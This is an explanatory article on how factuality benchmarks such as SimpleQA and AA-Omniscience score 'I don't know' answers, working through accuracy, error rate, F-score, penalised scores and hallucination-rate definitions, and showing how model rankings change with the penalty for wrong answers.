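# How scoring "I don't know" changes which language models look most truthful

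## How is a factual answer scored when the model may decline to answer?

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two language models that answer almost the same share of test questions correctly but differ widely in how many they get wrong. One answers 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and the other answers 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many facts from their training text. When asked for a fact it did not learn reliably, a model can still give a fluent, specific answer. Researchers call such answers hallucinations when they are plausible but false. They often measure the problem with a closed-book test, in which the model answers short questions with known answers without using web search, documents or other tools. The model can also abstain, by saying "I don't know" or something similar.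 Abstentions account for the gap between OpenAI's two models. o4-mini, which gave many wrong answers, abstained on 1% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%.

Most tests give no credit for declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests) and found only one that could give any credit for expressing uncertainty. The other nine scored it zero, the same as a wrong answer. To distinguish o4-mini from gpt-5-thinking-mini, a test has to count abstentions separately, and someone has to decide how to score them.

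### Sorting the responses

The best-known test that keeps a separate count of abstentions is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. Because models can phrase the same answer in many ways, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used another language model to grade the responses instead of simply comparing strings. This grader, a ChatGPT model with a long prompt, receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns a letter for "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it, and incorrect if it contradicts any part. It is "not attempted", SimpleQA's label for an abstention, if the reference answer is missing or incomplete but nothing in the response contradicts it.

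OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), illustrates the grades by asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" counts as wrong, and so does a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. A response that tells the user to search the internet counts as not attempted.

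Under the grader's instructions, abstention includes "I don't know", a request for more context, a response that names one of Barack Obama's two daughters and admits to being unsure of the other, and a vague figure such as "more than 50k" where the reference answer is 120k. Hedging does not change the grade of an answer that is otherwise right or wrong. A response that tentatively offers James as the name of Obama's child and recommends checking is still graded "incorrect", and one that names both daughters but then admits doubt still gets full marks.

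Wei and colleagues informally checked how well the grader applies these rules by reading 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, and disagreed with two of the grades. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) looked specifically for responses that were hard to grade. They collected responses from several models, had the grader mark each one ten times with its randomness turned up, and read those whose marks varied most. They found four recurring patterns. Two concerned correctness, such as whether to accept a number that was nearly right, and two concerned whether the model had attempted the question. For example, when asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department (reference answer: 7), one model replied that the show never gives an exact number. The grader could treat that reply as an abstention or as a false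 claim about the show, which would add to the model's count of errors.

Tests also differ on when a response counts as wrong and when it counts as declining to answer. SimpleQA's original instructions treat a list of possible answers as wrong if some of them are wrong. Haas and colleagues changed the rule so that a list of candidates counts as not attempted if the model doesn't commit to any of them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is also lenient. If a model answers that it doesn't know who devised a certain thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers who might have, the response counts as an abstention. Under SimpleQA's original instructions, it would very likely have counted as an error. AA-Omniscience also has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but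 at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8.

Results repeat fairly well when the rules stay the same. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a UK government collection of test code, reports a re-run of OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model on the Google team's version of the test. Accuracy was 10.8%, compared with a published 10.2%, and the model attempted 42.2% of the questions both times.

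### What SimpleQA asks

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write short questions, each with one indisputable answer. The finished test has 4,326 questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another is on which American station a Canadian reality series debuted. Writers had to ask "which city" rather than "where", for example, so that only one answer would fit. The answer could not change over time and had to be available by the end of 2023, which allows a fair comparison of models with training data up to that date. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people's names.

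The questions in SimpleQA were collected adversarially. Each writer saw responses from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. For most of the project the four were GPT-4 versions of various dates, but towards the end Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the test would contain some easier questions. Because this procedure lowers scores by design, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to how often it errs on the questions people ordinarily ask. Wei and colleagues also ran Anthropic's Claude models, to check whether selecting against OpenAI's models had made the test easy for other developers' models. The Claude models did not score especially well either.

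To check the answers, a second trainer answered every question without seeing the first trainer's answer. A question was kept only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. A third trainer then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 by hand and attributed 15 to grader errors and 13 to the third trainer's mistakes, mostly incomplete answers and misread sources. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other, so they estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

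Haas and colleagues at Google found wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions in SimpleQA, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,218 questions, then compared sources and dropped another 145, or 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. This 12% isn't comparable to the earlier 3%, because the first cut favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and faulty questions tend to be more common among those. The final version, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions, and models score on average about as well on it as on the original.

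Faulty questions affect some models more than others, because a model is marked wrong for giving the true answer when the reference answer is false, but not for abstaining. When 3% of the questions are faulty, this can shift an error rate by about three points, which is small compared with the 49-point gap between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### The measures, worked through on one model

Suppose a model is asked *N* = 100 questions. It answers *c* = 40 correctly and *w* = 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other *a* = 30. All the measures in use are calculated from these counts.

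| Measure | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 40% |
| Error rate | w / N | 30% |
| Precision on attempts | c / (c + w) | 57% |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2w + a) | 47% |
| Penalised score, with error penalty L | 100 × (c − L × w) / N | 40 at L = 0; 10 at L = 1; −50 at L = 3 |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / N | 10 |
| AA hallucination rate | w / (w + a) | 50% |

Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. Precision on attempts, which SimpleQA calls "correct given attempted", excludes abstentions, so it doesn't reflect how many questions the model skipped. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would have a precision of 100%.

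Wei and colleagues combined these two figures into the F-score, their harmonic mean, which is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers. A model that attempts everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, and a model with a precision of 80% reaches the same score with an accuracy of 19%. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, with pointing out a weakness in the formula, which is that a model always gains, on average, by answering when its chance of being right is above one half. A model can gain by guessing even below one half. The F-score equals twice the number of right answers divided by the number of questions asked plus the number attempted, so one further question adds 1 to the denominator if the model abstains and 2 if it answers, and a right answer adds 2 to the numerator. Answering therefore gives a higher score, on average, than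 abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. For the invented model that threshold is about 23%, so although the F-score gives abstention some credit, it still favours answers that are far more likely to be wrong than right.

The penalised score gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtracts L points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right on a question is *p*, answering yields *p* − (1 − *p*)L points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is the break-even probability, *t*. It is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues printed a penalty of 2 for 75% in their 2025 paper, but their own formula gives 3.) With no penalty, *t* is zero and the score is plain accuracy, so any guess with some chance of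 being right is worth making. Wei and colleagues recommend the penalised score because it avoids the F-score's loophole, but they concede that the choice of L is somewhat arbitrary.

A year later, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) rewarded abstentions instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns *t* and an error earns nothing. At *t* = 0.5, the invented model gets 40 points for its correct answers and 15 for its abstentions, an average of 0.55 per question. Subtracting *t* and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this average to the penalty scale, where it is 0.10, or 10 points per 100 questions, the same as under a penalty of 1. The two versions create identical incentives, and Kalai and colleagues chose the reward version because they find it easier to explain.

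The net score is the penalised score with L = 1. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Jackson and colleagues introduced it for AA-Omniscience as the "Omniscience Index", and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current results page, calls it the Net Score. On that page, partially correct answers neither add nor subtract points.

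### Two quantities called "hallucination rate"

OpenAI's post and the 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues both use "rate of hallucination" to mean the error rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions. Artificial Analysis instead divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which on its test includes wrong answers, partially correct answers and abstentions. For the invented model, the same thirty wrong answers give a rate of 30% by the first calculation and 50% by the second. To avoid confusion, "error rate" is the better name for the share of all questions answered wrongly, and "AA hallucination rate" for the Artificial Analysis figure.

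The AA hallucination rate equals the error rate divided by one minus accuracy, so the higher a model's accuracy, the larger its AA hallucination rate is relative to its error rate. When Jackson and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, it had an accuracy of 39% and an AA hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% is a share of the 61% of questions it did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, not 81%. On the current results page the highest accuracy is 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and at that level the AA hallucination rate is about three times the error rate. A model that never abstains and never gives a partially correct answer has an AA hallucination rate of 100%, whether it gets 95 questions in 100 wrong or only five.

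The choice of denominator can change which of two models looks worse. A second model with 80 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 5 abstentions would have half the invented model's error rate (15% against 30%) but a higher AA hallucination rate (75% against 50%).

Both calculations are valid. The error rate measures how often a model gives a false answer to a question from the test, and a developer can lower it by teaching the model more or by having it abstain more. The AA hallucination rate comes closer to isolating the tendency to answer without knowing, but its denominator, the questions a model did not answer correctly, differs between models. For a model that knows a great deal, the rate covers only the hardest questions, while for a weaker model it also covers many easier ones.

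### Wrong is not the same as confident

OpenAI's post describes hallucinations as cases in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". But the post's table counts every wrong answer, and the SimpleQA grader used for such figures ignores tone. If James is the wrong answer, "James" and "it may be James, but please check" add equally to the error rate. On these tests, "confident errors" is shorthand for wrong answers that a model gave when it could have declined.

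Wei and colleagues measured confidence separately from the grades, which come from a single ordinary response to each question. In one experiment, they asked models for a best guess and a percentage for how sure they were. Answers with higher percentages were correct more often, but the models consistently overstated their chances of being right. In the other, they asked a model the same question 100 times and recorded how often its most frequent answer came up. Accuracy also rose with that frequency, and the two roughly matched for o1-preview, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

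A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model guessed blindly, either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, an older test on which models repeated common human misconceptions. A model that has absorbed a misconception may repeat it as consistently as a fact, and would have no reason to abstain. The paper also cautions that when a program checks only for an exact match, an answer may fail just because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. SimpleQA's grader avoids much of this problem by comparing meaning, though the faulty questions remain.

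Kalai and colleagues admit in their 2025 paper that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained is crude. They call it "a false trichotomy", since it records neither the size of an error nor the degree of doubt. A date of birth wrong by one day gets the same score as one wrong by a century.

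## How can the less accurate model come out ahead?

If a test deducts points for wrong answers, a model with fewer correct answers can still score higher by giving sufficiently fewer wrong ones. The required difference in wrong answers depends on the error penalty L, the points deducted for each wrong answer.

### The penalty at which the order flips

Suppose that one model has both the larger share of correct answers (c₁, against c₂ for its rival) and the larger share of wrong answers (w₁ against w₂). Their penalised scores are c₁ − L × w₁ and c₂ − L × w₂. With no penalty, the first model leads by c₁ − c₂. Every increase in L costs it more than its rival, because it has more wrong answers, and the scores meet when L × (w₁ − w₂) equals c₁ − c₂. The less accurate model is therefore ahead whenever

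L > (c₁ − c₂) / (w₁ − w₂).

The two models from OpenAI's post show how low this threshold can be. OpenAI first published their results in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing report released with the GPT-5 models. On SimpleQA without web access, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. If a correct answer earns one point, the two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is (24 − 22) / (75 − 26) = 2/49, or about 0.04 points. With a penalty of even a twentieth of a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

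| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Penalised score at L = 0.1 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| Net score (L = 1) | −51 | −4 |
| Penalised score at L = 3 | −201 | −56 |
| F-score | 24% | 30% |
| Precision on attempts | 24% | 46% |
| AA hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |

o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points on accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini does better on every other measure in the table.

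o4-mini answered 99 of every 100 questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48. The 51 additional attempts added a net 2 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, a success rate of 2/51, or 3.9%. This is also the break-even probability for a penalty of 2/49. For any such pair, the order flips when the break-even probability rises above the success rate on the additional attempts. These figures are net because each model may have correctly answered some questions that the other did not, and the published totals do not show the overlap.

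A two-point lead obtained this way is little evidence of which model has more knowledge. gpt-5-thinking-mini would have matched o4-mini's accuracy by correctly answering only 2 of the 52 questions it declined. When Kalai and colleagues later told both models to make their best guess, gpt-5-thinking-mini overtook o4-mini.

The threshold of 0.04 is approximate because OpenAI rounds its results to whole percentages. The true value could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.06. In the 2026 re-run, which had no scoring rule in the prompt, the ranking flipped at about 0.08. All of these values are far below the penalty of 1 that the net score uses.

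### Pairs that no penalty can reorder

The formula gives a positive penalty only if the more accurate model also has more wrong answers. If it has fewer, it leads at every penalty, and its lead grows as L rises. OpenAI reports such a pair in the same table. The larger gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, while its predecessor o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly. That puts gpt-5-thinking one point ahead on accuracy and seven points ahead on net score.

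Researchers met the same problem earlier when comparing classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* plots each classifier by its false and true positive rates and draws straight lines through points with the same expected cost. The slope of these lines depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If that is unknown, one classifier is better than another only if it dominates across the whole plot. The same method works for language models, with error rate on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The slope of the line joining two models is then the penalty at which they tie. For o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini the line is almost flat, so they tie at a penalty close to zero. For gpt-5-thinking and o3 it slopes downwards, so they would tie only at a negative penalty, which would reward wrong answers.

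A flip also requires the more accurate model to abstain less often than the other. If neither model abstains, each one's error rate is 100% minus its accuracy, so the more accurate model scores higher whatever the penalty.

This probably helps to explain a result in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compared 31 models under grading schemes borrowed from education. On three multiple-choice tests, models could abstain and lost 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer, where n is the number of options. The resulting ranking correlated highly with the ranking by plain accuracy. On the two easier tests, the models rarely abstained, so the penalty had little effect on the ranking. The penalty was also mild. With four options, a wrong answer loses 1/3 of a point, so answering breaks even at a 25% chance of being right, the same chance as a blind guess. Schemes that tested other abilities, such as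 ruling out wrong options or correcting a first answer, changed the ranking more.

Flips do occur elsewhere at penalties a test designer might plausibly choose. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, rescored published results from four groups of models and found eight pairs that change order at a penalty below 2.3. They describe two of these flips as informative. One is at 0.041, which matches the OpenAI pair, and the other is at 0.834, where a model with 16% accuracy overtakes one with 39%.

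The second pair's numbers match the results that Jackson and colleagues published for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku and for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Haiku's AA hallucination rate of 26% corresponds to an error rate of about 22%, compared with 49% for GPT-5. At a penalty of 0.5, GPT-5 scores 14 and Haiku scores 5, but at a penalty of 1, Haiku leads with −6 to GPT-5's −10. The order of these two models therefore depends on the size of the penalty, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini at almost any penalty.

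### What each measure rewards

Developers can change how readily a model answers, and different measures reward different policies. We can compare the measures by considering one more question, which the model has a probability *p* of answering correctly, and working out whether answering or abstaining gives the better result on average.

When only accuracy is scored, answering adds *p*, the chance of being right, to the expected score and abstaining adds nothing, so a model gains by guessing whenever *p* is above zero. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, and the wrong answers would lower its accuracy no more than abstaining would. With a penalty above 1/364 (about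 0.003) for each wrong answer, these guesses would score worse on average than abstaining.

Under a penalised score, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* is above the break-even probability, L/(1 + L). The idea behind this threshold is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may "reject" an input, or decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes this approach as assigning one penalty to a wrong classification and another to a rejection. The system should abstain when the expected penalty for classifying is higher than the penalty for rejecting.

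Compared with a correct answer, an abstention on a test loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L points. Putting these losses into Chow's rule gives the break-even probability. The rule assumes that the system has the correct value of *p*. A model that overstates its chances of being right, as the models tested by Wei and colleagues did, will answer too often even if it applies the rule correctly.

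The F-score's threshold is half the model's current F-score. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a similar result for the F1 score, a common measure for classifiers that has the same structure. They showed that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the highest F1 score it can reach, so the threshold is never above 50%.

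The right decision on one item therefore depends on all the others. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a classifier should label an item positive even if it has only a 10% chance of being positive, provided no other item in the batch has a higher chance. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, an item needs more than about a 33% chance to be labelled positive. They also show that a classifier with no information about which items are positive gets its best expected score by labelling every item positive. By the same arithmetic, a language model that could not tell which of its answers were right would maximise its F-score on SimpleQA by answering every question.

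Precision on attempts, by contrast, improves with one more attempt only if that answer's chance of being right, *p*, is above the current precision. On average, the attempt changes precision from c/(c + w) to (c + *p*)/(c + w + 1), where c and w are now the numbers of right and wrong answers. An answer with a 40% chance of being right would raise o4-mini's precision of 24% and lower gpt-5-thinking-mini's precision of 46%. A model tuned for precision alone would end up giving only its surest answers.

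Lower is better for both the error rate and the AA hallucination rate, and a model can't lower either by answering a question instead of abstaining. An answer that might be wrong raises the error rate on average, and one that is certain to be right leaves it unchanged. The AA hallucination rate rises even if the answer is correct, because its denominator excludes correct answers. For the invented model from the previous section, the rate is 30/60, or 50%. If the model had answered one of the abstained questions correctly, the rate would be 30/59, or 50.8%. A wrong answer would make it 31/60, or 51.7%. Jackson and colleagues report this rate alongside accuracy and net score, both of which fall if a model withholds answers it knows.

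| Measure | Answering beats abstaining when *p* is above | Threshold for gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | zero | 0% |
| Penalised score | L/(1 + L) | 50% at L = 1; 75% at L = 3 |
| F-score | half the current F-score | 15% |
| Precision on attempts | the current precision | 46% |
| Error rate | no value (a certain answer ties) | none |
| AA hallucination rate | no value | none |

A developer could therefore improve gpt-5-thinking-mini's F-score by having it answer questions it has a 20% chance of getting right, but this would worsen its net score and precision.

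### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues state the incentive behind accuracy as a general result, which covers any grader that awards either 1 or 0 and always gives 0 to an abstention. If the test-taker knows this rule, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer will earn the point. At least one of the finitely many possible answers must earn the point, so at least one must have a chance above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero.

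The result holds only if some answer would earn the point. If a question has no acceptable answer, a guess and an abstention both score zero. The incentive to guess also varies with the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes this point about four older tests that give no credit for abstaining: the multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag, the mathematics test GSM8K, and the programming test HumanEval. Even a random pick has a fair chance of earning the point on a multiple-choice question, but on an open question, guessing is better than abstaining only if the model has some information about the answer.

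To see how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten tests from four prominent leaderboards, which they consulted in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several existing tests, and three tests appear on both. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each cover a single test.

Kalai and colleagues list how each benchmark treats "I don't know", and the following nine give no credit for it. GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BBH use multiple-choice or exact-match grading. Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH check whether an answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. Humanity's Last Exam uses both kinds of grading. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions, such as avoiding commas, and SWE-bench checks whether a software patch passes its tests.

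The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A response that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, so even the one test that gives some credit for abstaining may score a wrong answer higher than an honest refusal.

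Ten tests are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence. Some, such as SWE-bench and IFEval, do not test factual recall. HELM also includes tests, outside its main leaderboard, where "unknown" is sometimes the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this cannot replace a penalty for errors. A model that got every question wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

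The survey shows what the tests reward, but not that the tests made models guess. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers use the scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models, so small advantages for guessing add up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes a more direct route. When developers use GSM8K's problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses, any response without the matching number earns nothing, so an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer in training, just as in the test.

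Penalising errors during training does not reliably teach a model when to abstain, either. Che and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty for wrong answers on a mixture of questions, 80% of which it usually got wrong and 20% of which it nearly always got right. In all three runs, the model almost stopped answering the easy questions within ten training steps, although it still got about 95% of them right when forced to answer. Penalties on the hard questions had made it less likely to answer any question, and when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model did not stop answering the easy ones. As an alternative, they trained the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applied Chow's threshold to that confidence only after training. With this method, the model answered more questions as training went on, and its accuracy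 rose.

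## What did SimpleQA show about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2024 and 2025?

OpenAI released SimpleQA in autumn 2024, along with the first results. Wei and colleagues tested eight models, four from OpenAI and four from its competitor Anthropic. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and GPT-4o-mini was a smaller, cheaper version. o1-preview and o1-mini were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The Anthropic models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in order of increasing size, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight.

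### Eight models in autumn 2024

The table gives each model's results, with its rank in brackets. For error rate, first place goes to the lowest figure.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstained | Error rate | Precision on attempts | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% (1st) | 9.2% | 48.1% (5th) | 47.0% (1st) | 44.8% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% (2nd) | 1.0% | 60.8% (6th) | 38.6% (4th) | 38.4% (2nd) |
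| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% (3rd) | 35.0% | 36.1% (3rd) | 44.5% (2nd) | 35.0% (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% (4th) | 39.6% | 36.9% (4th) | 38.8% (3rd) | 29.3% (4th) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% (5th) | 0.9% | 90.5% (8th) | 8.7% (8th) | 8.6% (7th) |
| o1-mini | 8.1% (6th) | 28.5% | 63.4% (7th) | 11.3% (7th) | 9.4% (5th) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% (7th) | 75.0% | 19.3% (1st) | 22.9% (5th) | 9.2% (6th) |
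| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% (8th) | 75.3% | 19.6% (2nd) | 20.6% (6th) | 8.2% (8th) |

(Wei and colleagues printed 38.0% for GPT-4o's precision, but precision can't be lower than accuracy, and their own counts give 38.6%.)

The F-score gives some credit for abstaining, but it ranks the top four models in the same order as accuracy does. Ranking by error rate changes the order far more. The two smaller Claude 3 models move from the bottom two places to the top two, and o1-preview drops from first to fifth. All eight models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so every net score is negative, from −5 for o1-preview to −82 for GPT-4o-mini.

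Wei and colleagues noticed that the Claude models declined more questions than the GPT-4o models. They singled out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had far fewer correct answers than GPT-4o but also tried far fewer questions, so the two F-scores were similar. Their net scores differ more clearly, at −7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and −23 for GPT-4o. In every 100 questions, GPT-4o tried 34 more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 9 more right and 25 more wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore overtakes GPT-4o once a wrong answer loses more than 0.38 points, but it doesn't overtake o1-preview until the penalty exceeds 1.15 points.

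The smaller Claude 3 models are a more extreme case. Claude 3 Sonnet answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly, about a seventh of GPT-4o's share, but its net score was −14. Any penalty above 0.78 puts it ahead of GPT-4o, and with a penalty of 3 it has the highest score of all eight models. The technology news site The Decoder wrote that the Claude models performed worse than OpenAI's, but it praised the smaller ones for declining to answer when uncertain, which it saw as a sign that they recognised the limits of their knowledge.

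The results only partly support that praise. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku declined often, but they were still wrong on 77% and 79% of the questions they answered. Claude 3 Sonnet probably did decline mostly questions it would have got wrong. If it had declined at random, it would be expected to get about 23% right by answering every question, whereas GPT-4o-mini, which answered nearly all of them, got 9%.

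When OpenAI collected the questions, writers kept only those that at least one OpenAI model had got wrong. This probably raises the error rates of OpenAI's models more than those of Anthropic's, though nobody has measured by how much. Comparisons between two OpenAI models or two Claude models are therefore safer than comparisons between the two developers' models.

### Abstention and calibration in the first reasoning models

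o1-preview abstained on 9% of the questions and o1-mini on 29%, compared with about 1% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In its launch post, OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models may use their extra thinking to recognise when they don't know an answer.

The two small models show the effect most clearly. o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy, and the half-point difference could easily be chance on a test of this size. But o1-mini gave 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Their scores tie at a penalty of about 0.02 per wrong answer, lower than the 0.04 for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Of the larger models, o1-preview was more accurate than GPT-4o, and its error rate was 13 points lower, 8 points because it abstained more and the rest because it answered more questions correctly.

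If reasoning helps a model recognise what it doesn't know, the model should also be better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues found that o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o-mini. This held both when they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage and when they asked each question 100 times to see how often a model repeated an answer. They note that earlier research also found larger models to be better calibrated.

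The better-calibrated models did not abstain more often. o1-mini was less well calibrated than o1-preview but abstained three times as often. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and both answered nearly every question. The frequency of o1-preview's answers matched their accuracy most closely, yet it tried 91% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. Researchers can identify a model's unreliable answers by asking each question 100 times, but the model doesn't have those repetitions when it decides whether to answer once.

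### PersonQA and the step from o1 to o3

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a SimpleQA accuracy of 47% and an error rate of 44% for o1, compared with 38% and 61% for GPT-4o. Unlike any of the eight models in the first table, o1 gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

The next improvement was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It learned more facts from a larger round of initial training and did not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports an accuracy of 62.5% and an error rate of 37.1%, so the model abstained on fewer than one question in 200. It gave more right answers than o1 and fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher than o1 whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

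OpenAI's system cards from this period also report results on PersonQA, an internal test that asks for publicly available facts about people. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, wrote that as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details about the test (Willison, 2025). OpenAI does not give a formula for the "hallucination rate" in these cards, but on SimpleQA the figures closely match the error rate. If PersonQA works the same way, the questions answered neither correctly nor incorrectly are abstentions, as in the following table.

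| Model | Date of card | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | December 2024 | 28% | 52% | 20% | −24 |
| o1-preview | December 2024 | 55% | 23% | 22% | 32 |
| o1-mini | December 2024 | 20% | 27% | 53% | −7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 35 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 7 |
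| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 59 |
| o1 (later version) | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

The April 2025 results attracted the most attention, because o3 had twice the error rate of the older o1. OpenAI (2025) explained in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. The company added that it needed more research to understand the cause. Willison found the rise interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines.

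The numbers fit OpenAI's description. o3 tried 92% of the PersonQA questions and o1 tried 63%. The 29 additional attempts per 100 questions added a net 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. o3 therefore has the higher accuracy, but o1 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.71. On SimpleQA, the same card gives o3 an accuracy of 49% and an error rate of 51%, compared with 47% and 44% for o1. OpenAI called the effect minor there, but o3 never abstained, and its extra answers were wrong more than three times as often as they were right. More attempts account for the extra errors but don't explain why o3 was so much more willing to answer.

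OpenAI explained o4-mini's poor results differently. It had expected the model to do worse than o1 and o3 because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. But size cannot be the whole explanation. The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) had reported that o3-mini, also a small model, had an error rate of only 14.8%, the lowest in the table. o3-mini gave fewer right answers than o4-mini but less than a third as many wrong ones, because it declined nearly two thirds of the questions.

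A model's tendency to abstain also varies between tests. According to OpenAI, o3-mini answered 15% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 80.3% incorrectly, so it abstained on about 5%. On PersonQA it abstained on 63.5%. GPT-4o, o1 and o4-mini also abstained far more often on PersonQA than on SimpleQA. Outsiders don't have the PersonQA questions, so they cannot tell whether the models were less sure about people, more cautious about privacy, or responding to differences in the prompt. A model's error rate on one test is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

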